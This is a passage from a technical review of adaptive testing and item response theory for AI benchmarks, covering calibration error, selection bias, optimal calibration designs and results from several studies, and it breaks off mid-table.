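Such updates don't require any responses, because the information from a pass/fail item depends on the estimate of θ but not on whether the model passes. The evaluator can therefore also compromise between batches and strict sequence. Each time a machine becomes free, the evaluator re-estimates θ from the finished items and selects the next item, counting the items still running in the information matrix so that the machines don't all run items that measure the same thing. With ten machines, the estimate is only about nine responses behind that of a sequential test.

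## When the response model is estimated too

The convergence theorems of Li and Zhao, and of others, assume the item parameters are known, but in practice these are estimates that the evaluator fixes before the new model answers anything. The evaluator can then use the model's responses to correct a wrong guess about its capability, but not a wrong estimate of an item's difficulty.

For Rasch items, if b̂ᵢ is the estimated difficulty of item i, the error of the capability estimate is approximately

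$$\hat\theta-\theta \approx \frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)}{\sum_i\lambda_i}+\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i(\hat b_i-b_i)}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The first term comes from random variation in the responses and shrinks as the test gets longer. The second is a weighted average of the calibration errors. If 100 different items have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, that average has a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the random variation, so calibration error hardly matters. But under the theorems for repeatable items, a test can use the same few item types many times. If the evaluator's difficulty estimate for one type is 0.3 logits too high and the test uses only that type, the capability estimate converges to 0.3 logits above the true value.

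Adaptive selection can also favor items whose difficulty errors have the same sign. Suppose the true difficulties in a bank follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and maximum-likelihood calibration adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Many of the items that look hardest then have overestimated difficulties, and an item with an estimated difficulty of 3 has a true difficulty of 2.7 on average. A strong model gets mostly items that look hard and passes more of them than the formula predicts. If its true capability is 3, its estimated capability settles near 3.3, and a longer test narrows the confidence interval around this wrong value.

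### Selecting the overestimated items

When discriminations are estimated with error, a rule that selects the most informative items tends to pick those whose information is overestimated. Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance.

Suppose a bank has 500 items, all with a true discrimination of 1, and calibration estimates the logarithm of each discrimination with a standard error of 0.3. For an item of difficulty 0, this precision would take about 77 earlier models, if their capabilities were known and followed a standard normal distribution. The largest of 500 standard normal draws is 3.04 on average, so the item that looks best has an estimated discrimination of about e^(0.3 × 3.04), or 2.5. An item's information where capability equals its difficulty is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so the evaluator overstates this item's information there about sixfold.

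A longer test has to include less extreme items, but the overstatement remains large. If the evaluator can match every item's difficulty to the model, the 50 items with the highest estimated discriminations appear to give three times their true information, so the reported standard error is 0.16 when the true one is 0.28. An evaluator who stops when the reported standard error reaches 0.20 would use about 30 items, but reaching a true standard error of 0.20 takes 100 items.

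Overestimated discriminations can also distort the capability estimate. If a set of items has a discrimination of 1, a model one logit above their location passes 73% of them. An evaluator who believes the discrimination is 2.5 would conclude from the same pass rate that the model is only 0.4 logits above. The distortion disappears when the items match the model's capability, because a pass rate of one half implies that the model is at the items' location whatever their discrimination.

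Selecting items by estimated discrimination neither helps nor hurts in this bank, because all the items are equally good. Real items differ, so suppose the true log-discriminations also have a standard deviation of 0.3, which makes half of the variance in the estimates real. The top 50 of 500 items by estimated discrimination then give 79% of the information that the truly best 50 would give, compared with 40% for a random 50. Plug-in selection is therefore well worth doing here, even though the evaluator still believes the test is twice as informative as it is.

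### What simulations with human tests found

The classic study of this problem in adaptive testing is van der Linden and Glas (2000), as described by Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*. The study started from 100 items of an English test for Dutch schools and varied the number of people in the calibration sample. At every ability level, the selection rules favored items calibrated on fewer people, especially those calibrated on only 250. They almost never chose items with below-average discrimination. Under some conditions, the ability estimates had a larger average error when the ratio of bank size to test length was high, such as 1,200 items for a test of 20, than when it was lower. Along with more good items, a larger bank contains more items that look good by chance.

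Olea and colleagues repeated the exercise with banks of 197 and 788 simulated items, modelled on a real English grammar test, and a response model that accounted for guessing. They calibrated the items on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people and compared adaptive tests with tests made of randomly chosen items. With the larger bank and 500 people, more than 90% of the items selected in the adaptive tests at some middling ability levels had overestimated discriminations. In the random tests, about half did, as expected.

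For abilities between −1 and 2, the adaptive test's estimated information was about 30% too high with a calibration sample of 500 people, and almost 40% too high in the worst case. With 1,000 people, it was 12% to 24% too high. The ability estimates were affected much less. Between −0.5 and 1.5, they were equally accurate with either sample size. This agrees with the calculation above, in which overestimated discriminations distort the reported standard error much more than the choice of items.

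Even small calibration errors can matter when the items are similar. *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) gives an example with 100 items that differ only through calibration error. Each has a true discrimination of 1.4, estimated with a standard error of just 0.05, yet the ten items that look most informative at one ability appear 20% more informative than they are.

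These overstatements are much smaller than the sixfold one for a single item, because the calibration samples were larger, the tests used many items, and the selection rule also had to match each item's difficulty. AI evaluators seldom have 500 independent models, so they should expect larger overstatements unless strong priors shrink the estimates.

A high correlation between true and estimated capabilities does not rule the problem out. *The effects of item calibration sample size and item pool size* simulated 500 to 2,000 people and banks of 100 to 300 items, and found a high correlation under all conditions as long as the test was long enough. But a correlation doesn't detect a shift that affects every model's estimate equally, or a standard error that is too small.

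### How much of the optimum survives

If the estimated information matrices are close enough to the true ones, the plug-in design can't be much worse than the best design. Let Îᵢ be the estimated matrix of item i and Iᵢ the true one, and suppose that for every item in the bank

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,I_i \preceq \hat I_i \preceq (1+\varepsilon)\,I_i$$

The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality holds for the information in every direction, that is, for vᵀIᵢv with any vector v. Let ŵ be the allocation that maximises the determinant computed from the estimates. Then

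$$\text{D-efficiency}(\hat w) \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The proof follows the earlier one for errors in the logit, with 1 − ε and 1 + ε in place of e^{−δ} and e^{δ}. The matrix of any allocation satisfies the same inequalities as the individual items, so if w\* is the truly optimal allocation,

$$\begin{aligned}
\det M(\hat w) &\ge (1+\varepsilon)^{-d}\,\det \hat M(\hat w)\\
&\ge (1+\varepsilon)^{-d}\,\det \hat M(w^*)\\
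&\ge \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^{d}\det M(w^*)
\end{aligned}$$

Taking the d-th root gives the guarantee. Like the earlier bound, it also covers tests that use each item once, and it covers greedy tests if it is multiplied by their efficiency, as calculated from the estimated matrices.

An ε of 0.1 guarantees an efficiency of at least 82%, 0.2 guarantees 67%, and 0.5 guarantees 33%. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of the two limits, because an error common to all items makes the standard errors wrong but doesn't change the design.

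With several capabilities, an item fails the condition if its estimated loadings point in even a slightly wrong direction. One item's information lies entirely in the direction of its loadings, so there is some v for which the estimated information is zero and the true information is not, and no ε below 1 satisfies the inequality. But the proof uses the inequalities only for the total matrices of the two allocations it compares, and errors in direction may change those only slightly. Suppose calibration assigns coding items the loadings (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0) and estimates mathematics items correctly. For a test split evenly between the two types at θ = (0, 0), with all difficulties 0, the estimated total information is within 11% of the true value in every direction. An evaluator should therefore judge calibration errors by their effect on the whole test.

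The guarantee weakens as the bank grows, because ε has to cover the largest error in the bank. If errors are normally distributed, the largest of N errors grows slowly but without limit, roughly as √(2 ln N). The table assumes that errors in the log-discriminations are independent and that the difficulties are correct and match the model's capability. The last column uses the typical ratio between the largest underestimate and the largest overestimate in the bank.

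| Items in the bank | Highest estimate when all true discriminations are 1 (error 0.3) | Overstatement of that item's information | Guaranteed efficiency (error 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 times | 74% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.5 times | 61% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 6.2 times | 54% |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 10 times | 46% |

With an error of 0.3 and 500 items, the guaranteed efficiency is below 3%, but the actual efficiency was 79% in the example with real differences between items. The guarantee assumes that the errors fall in the worst possible places. It proves that good calibration leads to near-optimal selection, but it is almost useless to an evaluator with a few dozen earlier models and a large bank.

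### Averaging over the item parameters

A Bayesian calibration gives a posterior distribution for each item's parameters, and the evaluator can average the item's information over it instead of using a single estimate. This matters most for steep items, which have high discrimination. If an item with discrimination 3 has an estimated difficulty equal to the model's ability, its information at that estimate is 2.25. Averaging over uncertainty in the difficulty, with a standard deviation of one logit, lowers this to 1.03. For an item with discrimination 1, the same uncertainty lowers the information only from 0.25 to 0.21, so the steep item's advantage falls from nine times to five. If the steep item's estimated difficulty is two logits from the model's ability, averaging instead raises its information from 0.02 to 0.23, because the true difficulty may well be closer.

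Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, tried this on 11 AI benchmarks with 29,309 items and 12 models. The method starts from PSN-IRT, a neural network that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and ceiling on the pass probability. A Laplace approximation then puts a normal distribution around the weights of the network's last layer, which gives a posterior without retraining.

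According to the point estimates, 70% of the items had almost no information at the weakest model's ability, and 88% had almost none at the strongest model's. After averaging, these shares fell to 9% and 7%. Mandujano Reyes then selected subsets by each criterion and compared the resulting rankings of the 12 models with the ranking from the full bank. The table shows Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. The first number in each cell comes from scoring the subset by accuracy and the second from scoring it by estimated ability. The random column averages the study's two sets of 20 draws.

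| Items selected | Point estimate | Averaged over difficulty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

Averaging did better in all eight comparisons with 100 or more items and worse in both with 50. The reversal may not mean much, because 12 models form only 66 pairs and swapping the order of one pair changes τ by 0.03. The gaps at 50 items therefore amount to two to four swapped pairs. Mandujano Reyes suggests that a few point estimates happened to suit the ranking.

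More importantly, neither criterion reliably beat random selection. Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the target, because the full-bank ranking comes from the same fitted response model that scores the subsets, and almost any reasonable subset can recover it. That explains why random subsets did so well, but not why informed selection did worse, which could be due to capitalisation on chance. The averaging covers only difficulty, because the posterior predicted held-out responses poorly when discrimination also varied. Both criteria therefore still favour items with overestimated discriminations, and each item had responses from at most 12 models.

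Averaging over discrimination as well would need some care, because uncertainty raises the average of a². If the posterior of log a is normal with mean m and variance v, that average is e^(2m + 2v). With a standard deviation of 0.3, a matched item is credited with 20% more information just because it is poorly calibrated.

### Holding the estimates back

Shrinkage reduces the selection bias by moving each estimate towards the average for the bank. If the true log-discriminations have variance τ² and the estimate of an item's log-discrimination has error variance s², the evaluator multiplies the estimate's distance from the mean by τ²/(τ² + s²). Suppose the mean log-discrimination is 0 and τ is 0.3. One item has an estimated discrimination of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5 on the log scale, and another has 1.8 with a standard error of 0.15. Shrinkage lowers the first to 1.27 and the second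 only to 1.60, so the better-calibrated item now ranks higher. When all the errors are equally large, shrinkage leaves the order of the discriminations unchanged and mainly reduces the overstatement of precision.

In theory, estimates averaged over a correct posterior have no selection bias, because the evaluator has already used all the information on which the selection depends. But the prior may not fit the item bank. Olea and colleagues used priors for all item parameters and still found overstatements of 30%.

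A more conservative approach is to subtract a margin for error from each item's estimated information. Veldkamp and Verschoor rank the items by estimated information and subtract the most from those at the top. In a bank of 306 items, the top item loses about 2.7 standard deviations of its estimated information, and items in the middle lose almost nothing. They also describe a less cautious version that assumes serious errors in only a limited number of items. In their simulations, though, accounting for uncertainty had a smaller effect than they expected.

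An evaluator can also calibrate twice. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, treat adaptive testing as a case of choosing the best subset of variables, a problem in which statisticians usually check the choice on fresh data. In a 2002 study by Willse that Olea and colleagues describe, one calibration supplied the parameters for selecting items and another those for scoring. In the bank of 500 equal items, splitting the earlier models into two halves raises each error from 0.3 to about 0.42. This makes the selection noisier, but the selected items no longer have unusually large errors in the half used for scoring. The average overstatement there is 43%, compared with sixfold for the top item under a single calibration.

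Exposure limits, which cap how often each item appears across tests, prevent the selection rule from always choosing the apparent best items. Test companies introduced them mainly to keep popular items from leaking. In the 2000 study by van der Linden and Glas, a standard exposure-control method only partly relieved the problem. Olea and colleagues tried two other methods. Choosing the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate, whatever its discrimination, removed almost all of the bias but made the ability estimates less accurate. The progressive method, which starts with nearly random choices and gives information more weight as the test goes on, reduced the share of items with overestimated discriminations by 5% to 10% at most ability levels without making the ability estimates less accurate. The progressive method is probably the better compromise for an evaluator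 mainly concerned with choosing items.

Unlike these methods, recalibration adds data, because each newly tested model can serve as a calibration model for the next one. However, the evaluator has to allow for the error in that model's estimated capability. *A Comparative Study of Online Pretest Item Calibration/Scaling Methods in CAT* (2000) found that the method that treats estimated abilities as true had the largest error of those compared.

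Responses from adaptive tests are also of little use for recalibrating discriminations. When a model is x logits away from an item's location, its response provides λ(x)x² of information about the item's log-discrimination, which is zero at x = 0. Adaptive selection keeps x close to zero, so new responses improve the difficulty estimates but hardly improve the discrimination estimates, where the selection bias arises. An evaluator who wants better discrimination estimates has to run some models on items that are too easy or too hard for them.

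### Choosing which models to calibrate on

This reverses the design problem, since the evaluator now chooses test takers to measure an item. If the evaluator runs half of the models at x logits above the item's location and half at x logits below, the determinant of the information about a and the location is λ(x)²x². The discrimination cancels out. Setting the derivative of λ(x)x to zero gives

$$x\tanh(x/2) = 1$$

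The solution is x = 1.543, which places the models 1.543/a above and below the item's location. Their pass probabilities there are 0.82 and 0.18, the values Atkinson and Woods found. Models closer to the item provide little information about the slope of the curve, and models further away have nearly certain outcomes.

With this arrangement, the standard error of the log-discrimination is about 1.7/√n for n models. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes 32 models, compared with 77 if their capabilities follow a standard normal distribution. With twelve models, the standard error is about 0.5 even under the best arrangement, and the approximation understates the error for so few models.

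Berger's sequential designs had to deal with unknown test-taker abilities as well as the usual dependence on unknown parameters. People who evaluate AI models have an advantage over schools here, because an earlier model may already have answered thousands of other items and can take new ones at any time.

But evaluators can't always find a model with a capability of exactly 2.04. Ul Hassan and Miller (2019), in *Optimal Item Calibration for Computerized Achievement Tests*, address this by limiting the design to the available test takers. They prove an equivalence theorem for this restricted problem, and the optimal design usually takes everyone whose ability falls within certain intervals. The table shows how many more test takers random allocation needs to reach the same determinant as the optimal design, when ability in the available population is standard normal and 10% of that population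 is used to calibrate the item.

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Extra test takers under random allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1.5 | −1.2 | 53% |
| 1.6 | 2.0 | 119% |

The gain is largest for the hard item because a random sample contains few people strong enough to pass it. This shortage also changes the best design. When 35% of the population calibrates the hard item, the ideal abilities to sample would be 1.04 and 2.97, but the restricted design takes people between 0.04 and 0.61 and everyone between 1.09 and 5.42. Taking the people closest to the ideal points would be less efficient. Evaluators face the same shortage of strong test-takers with items at the limit of what current models can do.

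These gains depend on the designer knowing roughly what the item parameters are. Bjermo, Fackle Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test*, measured how much of the gain remains without that knowledge. They simulated the calibration of 40 multiple-choice items on 39,321 people, each of whom answered ten items, and compared optimal with random allocation.

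| What the designer knows | Gain in D-efficiency over random allocation |
|---|---|
| True abilities and item parameters | 15.5% |
| Estimated abilities, true item parameters | 10.3% |
| Estimated abilities, item parameters estimated from 200 people | 4.8% |

Estimating the item parameters removed about half of the gain that was left after estimating the abilities. Although there was still a gain on average, some items were estimated less efficiently than under random allocation, and one had a relative efficiency of only 84%. The design tended to undersample the easiest item in each group of four, whose guessing rate is hard to estimate. Plug-in design therefore loses most of its advantage in the calibration stage too, even with a very large sample.

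If each of 40 test takers can answer five of 20 items, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶⁷ possible assignments. Bjermo and Miller (2026), in *Algorithms for optimizing model-based incomplete block designs*, search these assignments by exchanging items where the directional derivative of the criterion indicates a large improvement, much as Frank-Wolfe uses the sensitivities. On larger problems, their results came close to those of simulated annealing, a random search, in much less time. Van der Linden and Jiang (2020), in *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration*, place new items inside an ordinary adaptive test. They choose both the established items and the new ones by a Bayesian form of D_s-optimality, and the new items can be mixed in so that test takers can't tell which are which. An evaluator could likewise add a few uncalibrated items to every test and build up the item bank as new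 models arrive.

### When the formula itself is wrong

More calibration data makes the estimates of the item parameters more precise, but it can't fix a response model that is wrong for all parameter values. A posterior distribution doesn't account for this error either, because it assumes that the model's formula is correct.

The formula can fail if the response model leaves out a capability. Suppose a model has a coding capability of 1 and a mathematics capability of −1, and the evaluator fits a response model with a single capability to items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The estimate will be near 1 if all the items test coding, −1 if they all test mathematics, and 0 if the test is an equal mixture. With 100 items, the reported standard error is about 0.2 in each case. The estimate therefore depends on which items the selection rule selects. If the earlier models differed more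 in mathematics than in coding, calibration may give the mathematics items higher discriminations, and the test will then consist mostly of mathematics.

This concern is realistic for AI systems, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained less than half of the variance between models across eight safety benchmarks. An evaluator can either fit more capabilities, which requires estimating more loadings from the same few models, or fix each subject's share of the test.

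Suppose a test of 100 matched Rasch items consists of ten groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2 even when θ is known. The variance of the total score is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what the formula predicts, and the true standard error is 0.33 instead of 0.20. Dependence among the earlier models' responses also inflates the estimated discriminations, because the capability estimated in calibration can partly reflect whatever the items in a group share. Selection by information would then favour redundant items. Limiting the number of items from each group prevents the worst of this without changing the response model.

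Contamination means that a model has seen test items during training. According to Mandujano Reyes, Zhou and colleagues found signs of likely contamination in mainstream benchmarks when they introduced PSN-IRT in 2026, along with items that are too easy to separate strong models. If a new model has memorised a fraction c of the items and passes those with certainty, an adaptive test keeps raising the difficulty until the overall pass rate is one half. For Rasch items, the estimate settles where

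$$c+(1-c)\,\sigma(\theta-\hat\theta) = \tfrac12$$

If the model has memorised 10% of the items, its estimated capability is 0.22 logits too high. If it has memorised 30%, the estimate is 0.92 logits too high. Running more items from the same bank does not reduce this error.

Items that leak after calibration harm selection more than items the earlier models had already memorised. When weak models have memorised an item, they pass it as often as strong ones, so its estimated discrimination falls and the rule avoids it.

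Evaluators can check for this by mixing in private items of the same estimated difficulty. Suppose the fitted formula predicts 20 passes on 40 public items and 20 on 40 private ones, but the AI model passes 26 public items and 14 private ones. If the formula is right, the gap of 12 has a standard error of 4.5, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Glas's *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment* compares three statistics for monitoring a whole item bank, which test whether new responses from adaptive testing still fit the response model. They had moderate to good power to detect shifts in difficulty and guessing. These tests need many responses per item, but an AI benchmark may get only a few new models a month.

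New models that are stronger than all earlier ones raise problems of both kinds. Suppose 12 earlier models are all four logits below an item of discrimination 1. Each gives only 7% as much information about the item's difficulty as a model whose ability equals that difficulty, and the standard error of the difficulty estimate is about 2.2 logits. There is an 80% chance that none of the 12 passes the item, in which case maximum likelihood gives no finite difficulty. Adding earlier models of the same strength would gradually reduce the estimation error.

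Some items have an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, so even an excellent model sometimes fails them. If the true ceiling on the pass rate is 95%, a model four logits above the items' location passes 93% of them instead of 98%. An evaluator who uses the two-parameter formula would place it only 2.6 logits above. Results from models that pass half of the time or less provide almost no information about the ceiling, so the first strong models have to take some items that look too easy for them, although an information-based rule would never choose those items.

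## What happened when these methods were tried on AI benchmarks

A tested model's true capabilities are unknown on a real benchmark, so trials usually judge a method by how closely it recovers the score or ranking that running every item would give. A method can do well by selecting better items, using a response model that fits better, or reconstructing the score better from the same responses. Most trials change at least two of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much the selection rule contributes.

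### What selection and reconstruction can each contribute

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items. The model has a 50% chance of passing each of 200 harder items and a 95% chance of passing each of 300 easier ones, so its expected score is 77%. The evaluator can run 200 items. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) of several estimates of the full score, assuming the evaluator's predicted pass probabilities are right. The last column gives the bias if the model passes only 90% of the easier items.

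| Items run | Estimate of the full score | Typical error | Bias if predictions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random items | Plain pass rate | 2.3 points | None |
| 80 random harder items, 120 random easier items | Plain pass rate | 2.0 points | None |
| 200 random items | Predicted score plus average prediction error | 2.0 points | None |
| 200 random items | Observed results, predictions for the rest | 1.2 points | 1.8 points too high |
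| The 200 harder items | Observed results, predictions for the rest | 0.8 points | 3.0 points too high |

The plain pass rate on the 200 harder items would be about 50%, 27 points too low, because the selection leaves out the items the model usually passes.

Stratified sampling, in the second row, is unbiased like simple random sampling, and it also prevents an unlucky draw with too many easy items. It needs only a rough ordering of the items by difficulty.

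The estimate in the third row uses the response model but doesn't rely on it:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-p_i)$$

The first sum is the predicted score for the whole benchmark, and the second corrects it by the average prediction error on the random sample S. If the predictions are 3 points too high on average, the correction lowers the estimate by 3 points on average.

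In the last two rows, the only error comes from items that the evaluator didn't run. If the predicted probabilities are right, the error's variance is the sum of λᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over those items, divided by N². Running the harder items removes the most uncertain outcomes from this sum, so it improves the score estimate even if the evaluator learns nothing new about θ. The improvement is substantial when the evaluator runs 200 of 500 items and negligible when it is 100 of 14,000. But the evaluator never runs an easier item, so there are no responses that could show that the predictions for those items are too high.

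A fixed informative subset can also distort rankings when the evaluator scores it by pass rate. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) split a translated version of MMLU by language and subject and kept the half of each part that was most informative at θ = 0. For models left out of the calibration, the typical rank correlation between pass rates on the half and on the whole was 0.83 when they selected items with a two-parameter response model and 0.69 when they added a guessing parameter. On translated mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works, the correlation was about 0.95 with or without the guessing parameter.

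### The production agent

The most direct test of D-optimal selection on an AI benchmark comes from She and Lin. They collected 574 runs of their analytics agent over 52 days, calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days, and tested on the 287 later ones. For each test run, they used the results on some of the 519 questions to estimate the pass rate on all of them. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points.

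| Questions run | Random | Stratified by difficulty | Clustered by past results | Adaptive, one capability | Adaptive, D-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 5.82 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 2.77 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.46 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The random column gives the plain pass rate, averaged over 20 draws. The stratified subset contains the middle question from each difficulty band, and the clustered subset contains one question from each group of questions with similar past results. For both subsets, the estimate blends a weighted pass rate with a reconstructed score. The adaptive methods use only the reconstructed score.

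D-optimal selection had the lowest error at every test length in the table except 50 questions, where clustering was slightly better. Random sampling would need about 180 questions to match the error of D-optimal selection at 100. D-optimal selection also ranked the runs better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 at 100 questions compared with 0.91 for random sampling.

Reconstruction explains little of the stratified subset's advantage over random sampling. At 100 questions, the stratified subset's error was 2.71 points with the weighted pass rate alone and 2.65 with the blend. Reconstruction helped the clustered subset more, reducing its error from 2.93 to 2.46.

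She and Lin also tried filling in missing results without a response model, by reusing the usual verdict on questions whose outcomes had seldom changed. This did worse than random sampling. The error was 1.54 points after running 69% of the questions, compared with 0.93 points after running a random 67%. The reused verdicts can't reflect anything new in the current run.

The response model seems to matter a lot. Adaptive testing with the Rasch model, which assumes one capability and equal discriminations, did much worse than random sampling at 20 and 50 questions and only caught up at about 75. If the model were right, questions matched to the agent would measure its capability better than random ones, so the poor result suggests that the model describes this agent badly. With several capabilities and D-optimal selection, the error at 50 questions fell from 6.46 to 2.81. But this change replaced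 the response model, the selection rule and the reconstruction together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the response model alone.

She and Lin did not combine the multidimensional response model with random questions, so no comparison in the study isolates the effect of the D-optimal rule. The closest comparison is with the clustered subset, whose reconstruction also uses a multidimensional model. Its error at 200 questions was 2.12 points, about twice the D-optimal figure, which suggests that the choice of questions matters. But clustering also did worse than random sampling at 200 questions, so much of the gap may be due to bad clusters. With 200 of the 519 questions run, D-optimal selection probably also benefits from running the most uncertain ones, as in the example above. A simpler rule that chose the questions closest to even odds under the same response model might have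 the same benefit.

### Why the team deployed fixed subsets

Despite these results, the team deployed difficulty-stratified subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Its evaluation system runs questions in parallel, whereas adaptive testing has to wait for responses and keep a separate capability estimate for each run. With a fixed subset, developers know the workload in advance and can see which questions changed from pass to fail between two versions of the agent. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of benchmark compression, also notes that adaptive selection takes longer and makes models harder to compare because each one gets a different test.

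The loss of accuracy was moderate. A stratified subset of 150 questions had an error of 2.00 points, almost the same as the error from 100 questions selected adaptively by D-optimality. If a team can run questions in parallel, 50 extra questions may well take less time than 100 rounds of selection.

She and Lin also applied the fixed subsets, without recalibration, to 299 runs from five other agent families, which differed in their tools, frameworks and underlying models. The error was lower than for random sampling at 11 of 12 test lengths. At 200 questions, it was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. Calibrating on 14 runs from a single day worked almost as well as calibrating on all 287, with errors of 1.41 and 1.40 points for subsets of 200 questions.

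These results may not carry over to D-optimal selection, because a set of loadings is much harder to estimate than a difficulty ordering. She and Lin did not test D-optimal selection on the other agents. They also did not try a fixed D-optimal subset designed for the range of earlier runs, which would have kept all the practical advantages, or a pilot followed by one optimised batch, which would have kept most of the parallelism.

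### Predicting performance on unseen tasks

Krumdick and colleagues tried the harder problem of using a few items from some tasks to predict scores on different tasks. For this they built WILD, a dataset recording whether each of 65 models passed each of 109,564 items. The items come from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks, and the models come from 26 organisations. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on 55 models and tested on the other ten.

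When the method could choose items from 16 tasks, it predicted scores on 112 other tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 points after 128. Part of this error is unavoidable, because each task's score is measured on only 128 held-out items. If a model's long-run pass rate is 70%, a prediction of 70% would still miss the measured score by about 3 points on average.

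Krumdick and colleagues used the same multidimensional response model for random and selected items, so this trial isolates the effect of item selection better than the production study does. Adaptive V-optimal selection consistently did better than random selection. Clustering the items or spreading them evenly over the tasks had no clear advantage over random selection beyond about 64 items.

With 16 items, a one-capability response model with information-based selection was about as accurate as the model with several capabilities, but with 128 items the model with several capabilities had a lower error on every task. The extra capabilities made almost no difference when the aim was to predict the score on a single benchmark from its own items. In that case, the error after 16 items was 5.39 points with one capability and 5.46 with several.

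Krumdick and colleagues chose V-optimality based on preliminary experiments, but they give no figures for D-optimality from those experiments. The choice makes sense given their aim of predicting performance on target tasks. A D-optimal test is designed to measure every capability well, including those that hardly affect the target tasks. In WILD, a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance, so measuring that factor well matters most for prediction.

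Switching from D-optimality to V-optimality would probably bring a modest gain. Suppose there are three capabilities, each item tests only one of them, and all items are equally informative. If the capabilities account for 70%, 15% and 15% of the total squared loadings on the target items, a V-optimal test gives them 52%, 24% and 24% of its items. A D-optimal test gives each capability a third of its items and needs about 16% more items to predict equally well.

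Accounting for token use made a larger difference. Random selection needed almost 400,000 tokens to bring the error below 7 points. V-optimal selection needed 141,000, and dividing each item's value by the number of tokens it was expected to use reduced this to 22,000. The adjusted rule often chose reading-comprehension questions and items from MMLU's miscellaneous category, which took only about 120 tokens each. It avoided the intermediate algebra problems that the unadjusted rule often selected. Choosing the items expected to use the fewest tokens worked much worse, so the savings also depended on how informative the items were.

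Krumdick and colleagues left explicit reasoning models out of the main study because they cost more to run and add settings such as reasoning effort. This particularly limits the cost result, because the rule predicts an item's cost from the average over earlier models. A reasoning model may use far more tokens on hard items than on easy ones, and the items that are informative about a strong model tend to be hard. Changing the reasoning effort may also change the model's capabilities, in which case each setting would need its own estimate. A small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned, but one model is not enough to support a general conclusion.

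The strongest models in WILD, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are far behind current ones, and most of its tasks are short. Because the models were split at random, the test models resembled the calibration models. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the methods would work on long agent tasks or for a new model that outperforms all its predecessors.

### D-optimal selection with defective questions

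Benchmarks for models that process both images and text often contain questions that a model can answer from the text alone. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) introduces a response model called M3IRT to detect these questions. M3IRT describes each tested model by four capabilities: basic reasoning, using images, using text, and combining the two. Calibration separates these capabilities using answers to the same question with and without its image and text. An adaptive test then selects questions by D-optimality.

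M3IRT was tested with 24 vision-language models on the benchmarks MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench (23 models on the last). Half of the questions in each test bank were defective, made by swapping images or text between questions. A good method had to recover the models' ranking on the original benchmark despite these defective questions.

With 1% of the questions, M3IRT reached a rank correlation of 0.9 on SEED-Bench and 0.8 on MMMU. On MathVista, it reached 0.84 with 2% of the questions but needed 30% to reach 0.9, and by then random selection did about as well.

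The D-optimal rule was probably not the main reason for the good results. A simpler version, M2IRT, adds the four parts into a single ability for each question format and selects questions by ordinary Fisher information. It reached a correlation of 0.9 using 3% of the questions on both MMMU and SEED-Bench. An ordinary multidimensional response model that also used the information matrix, but did not separate image and text abilities, selected many more defective questions. M2IRT and M3IRT both use data on how models answer when the image or text is missing, and this seems to be what helped.

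Those data add to the work of calibration, since a complete set requires up to four answers per question from each earlier model. Real defects may also be harder to detect than swapped images, which often leave a question with no sensible answer.

### One capability and thousands of calibration models

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, with one capability per benchmark and plenty of calibration data. Its system, ATLAS, calibrates each of five benchmarks on between 3,467 and 4,680 models, using a response model that allows for guessing. ATLAS selects each item at random from the five most informative at the current capability estimate, which is a slightly randomised version of the D-optimal rule for one capability. It stops once the standard error is low enough, after at least 30 items.

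The table compares 100 random items with the most precise version of ATLAS, which stops at a standard error of 0.1. Each cell gives the random result, then the ATLAS result. The ability error is the distance from the estimate based on all items, and the score error is in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items in ATLAS test | Ability error | Score error |
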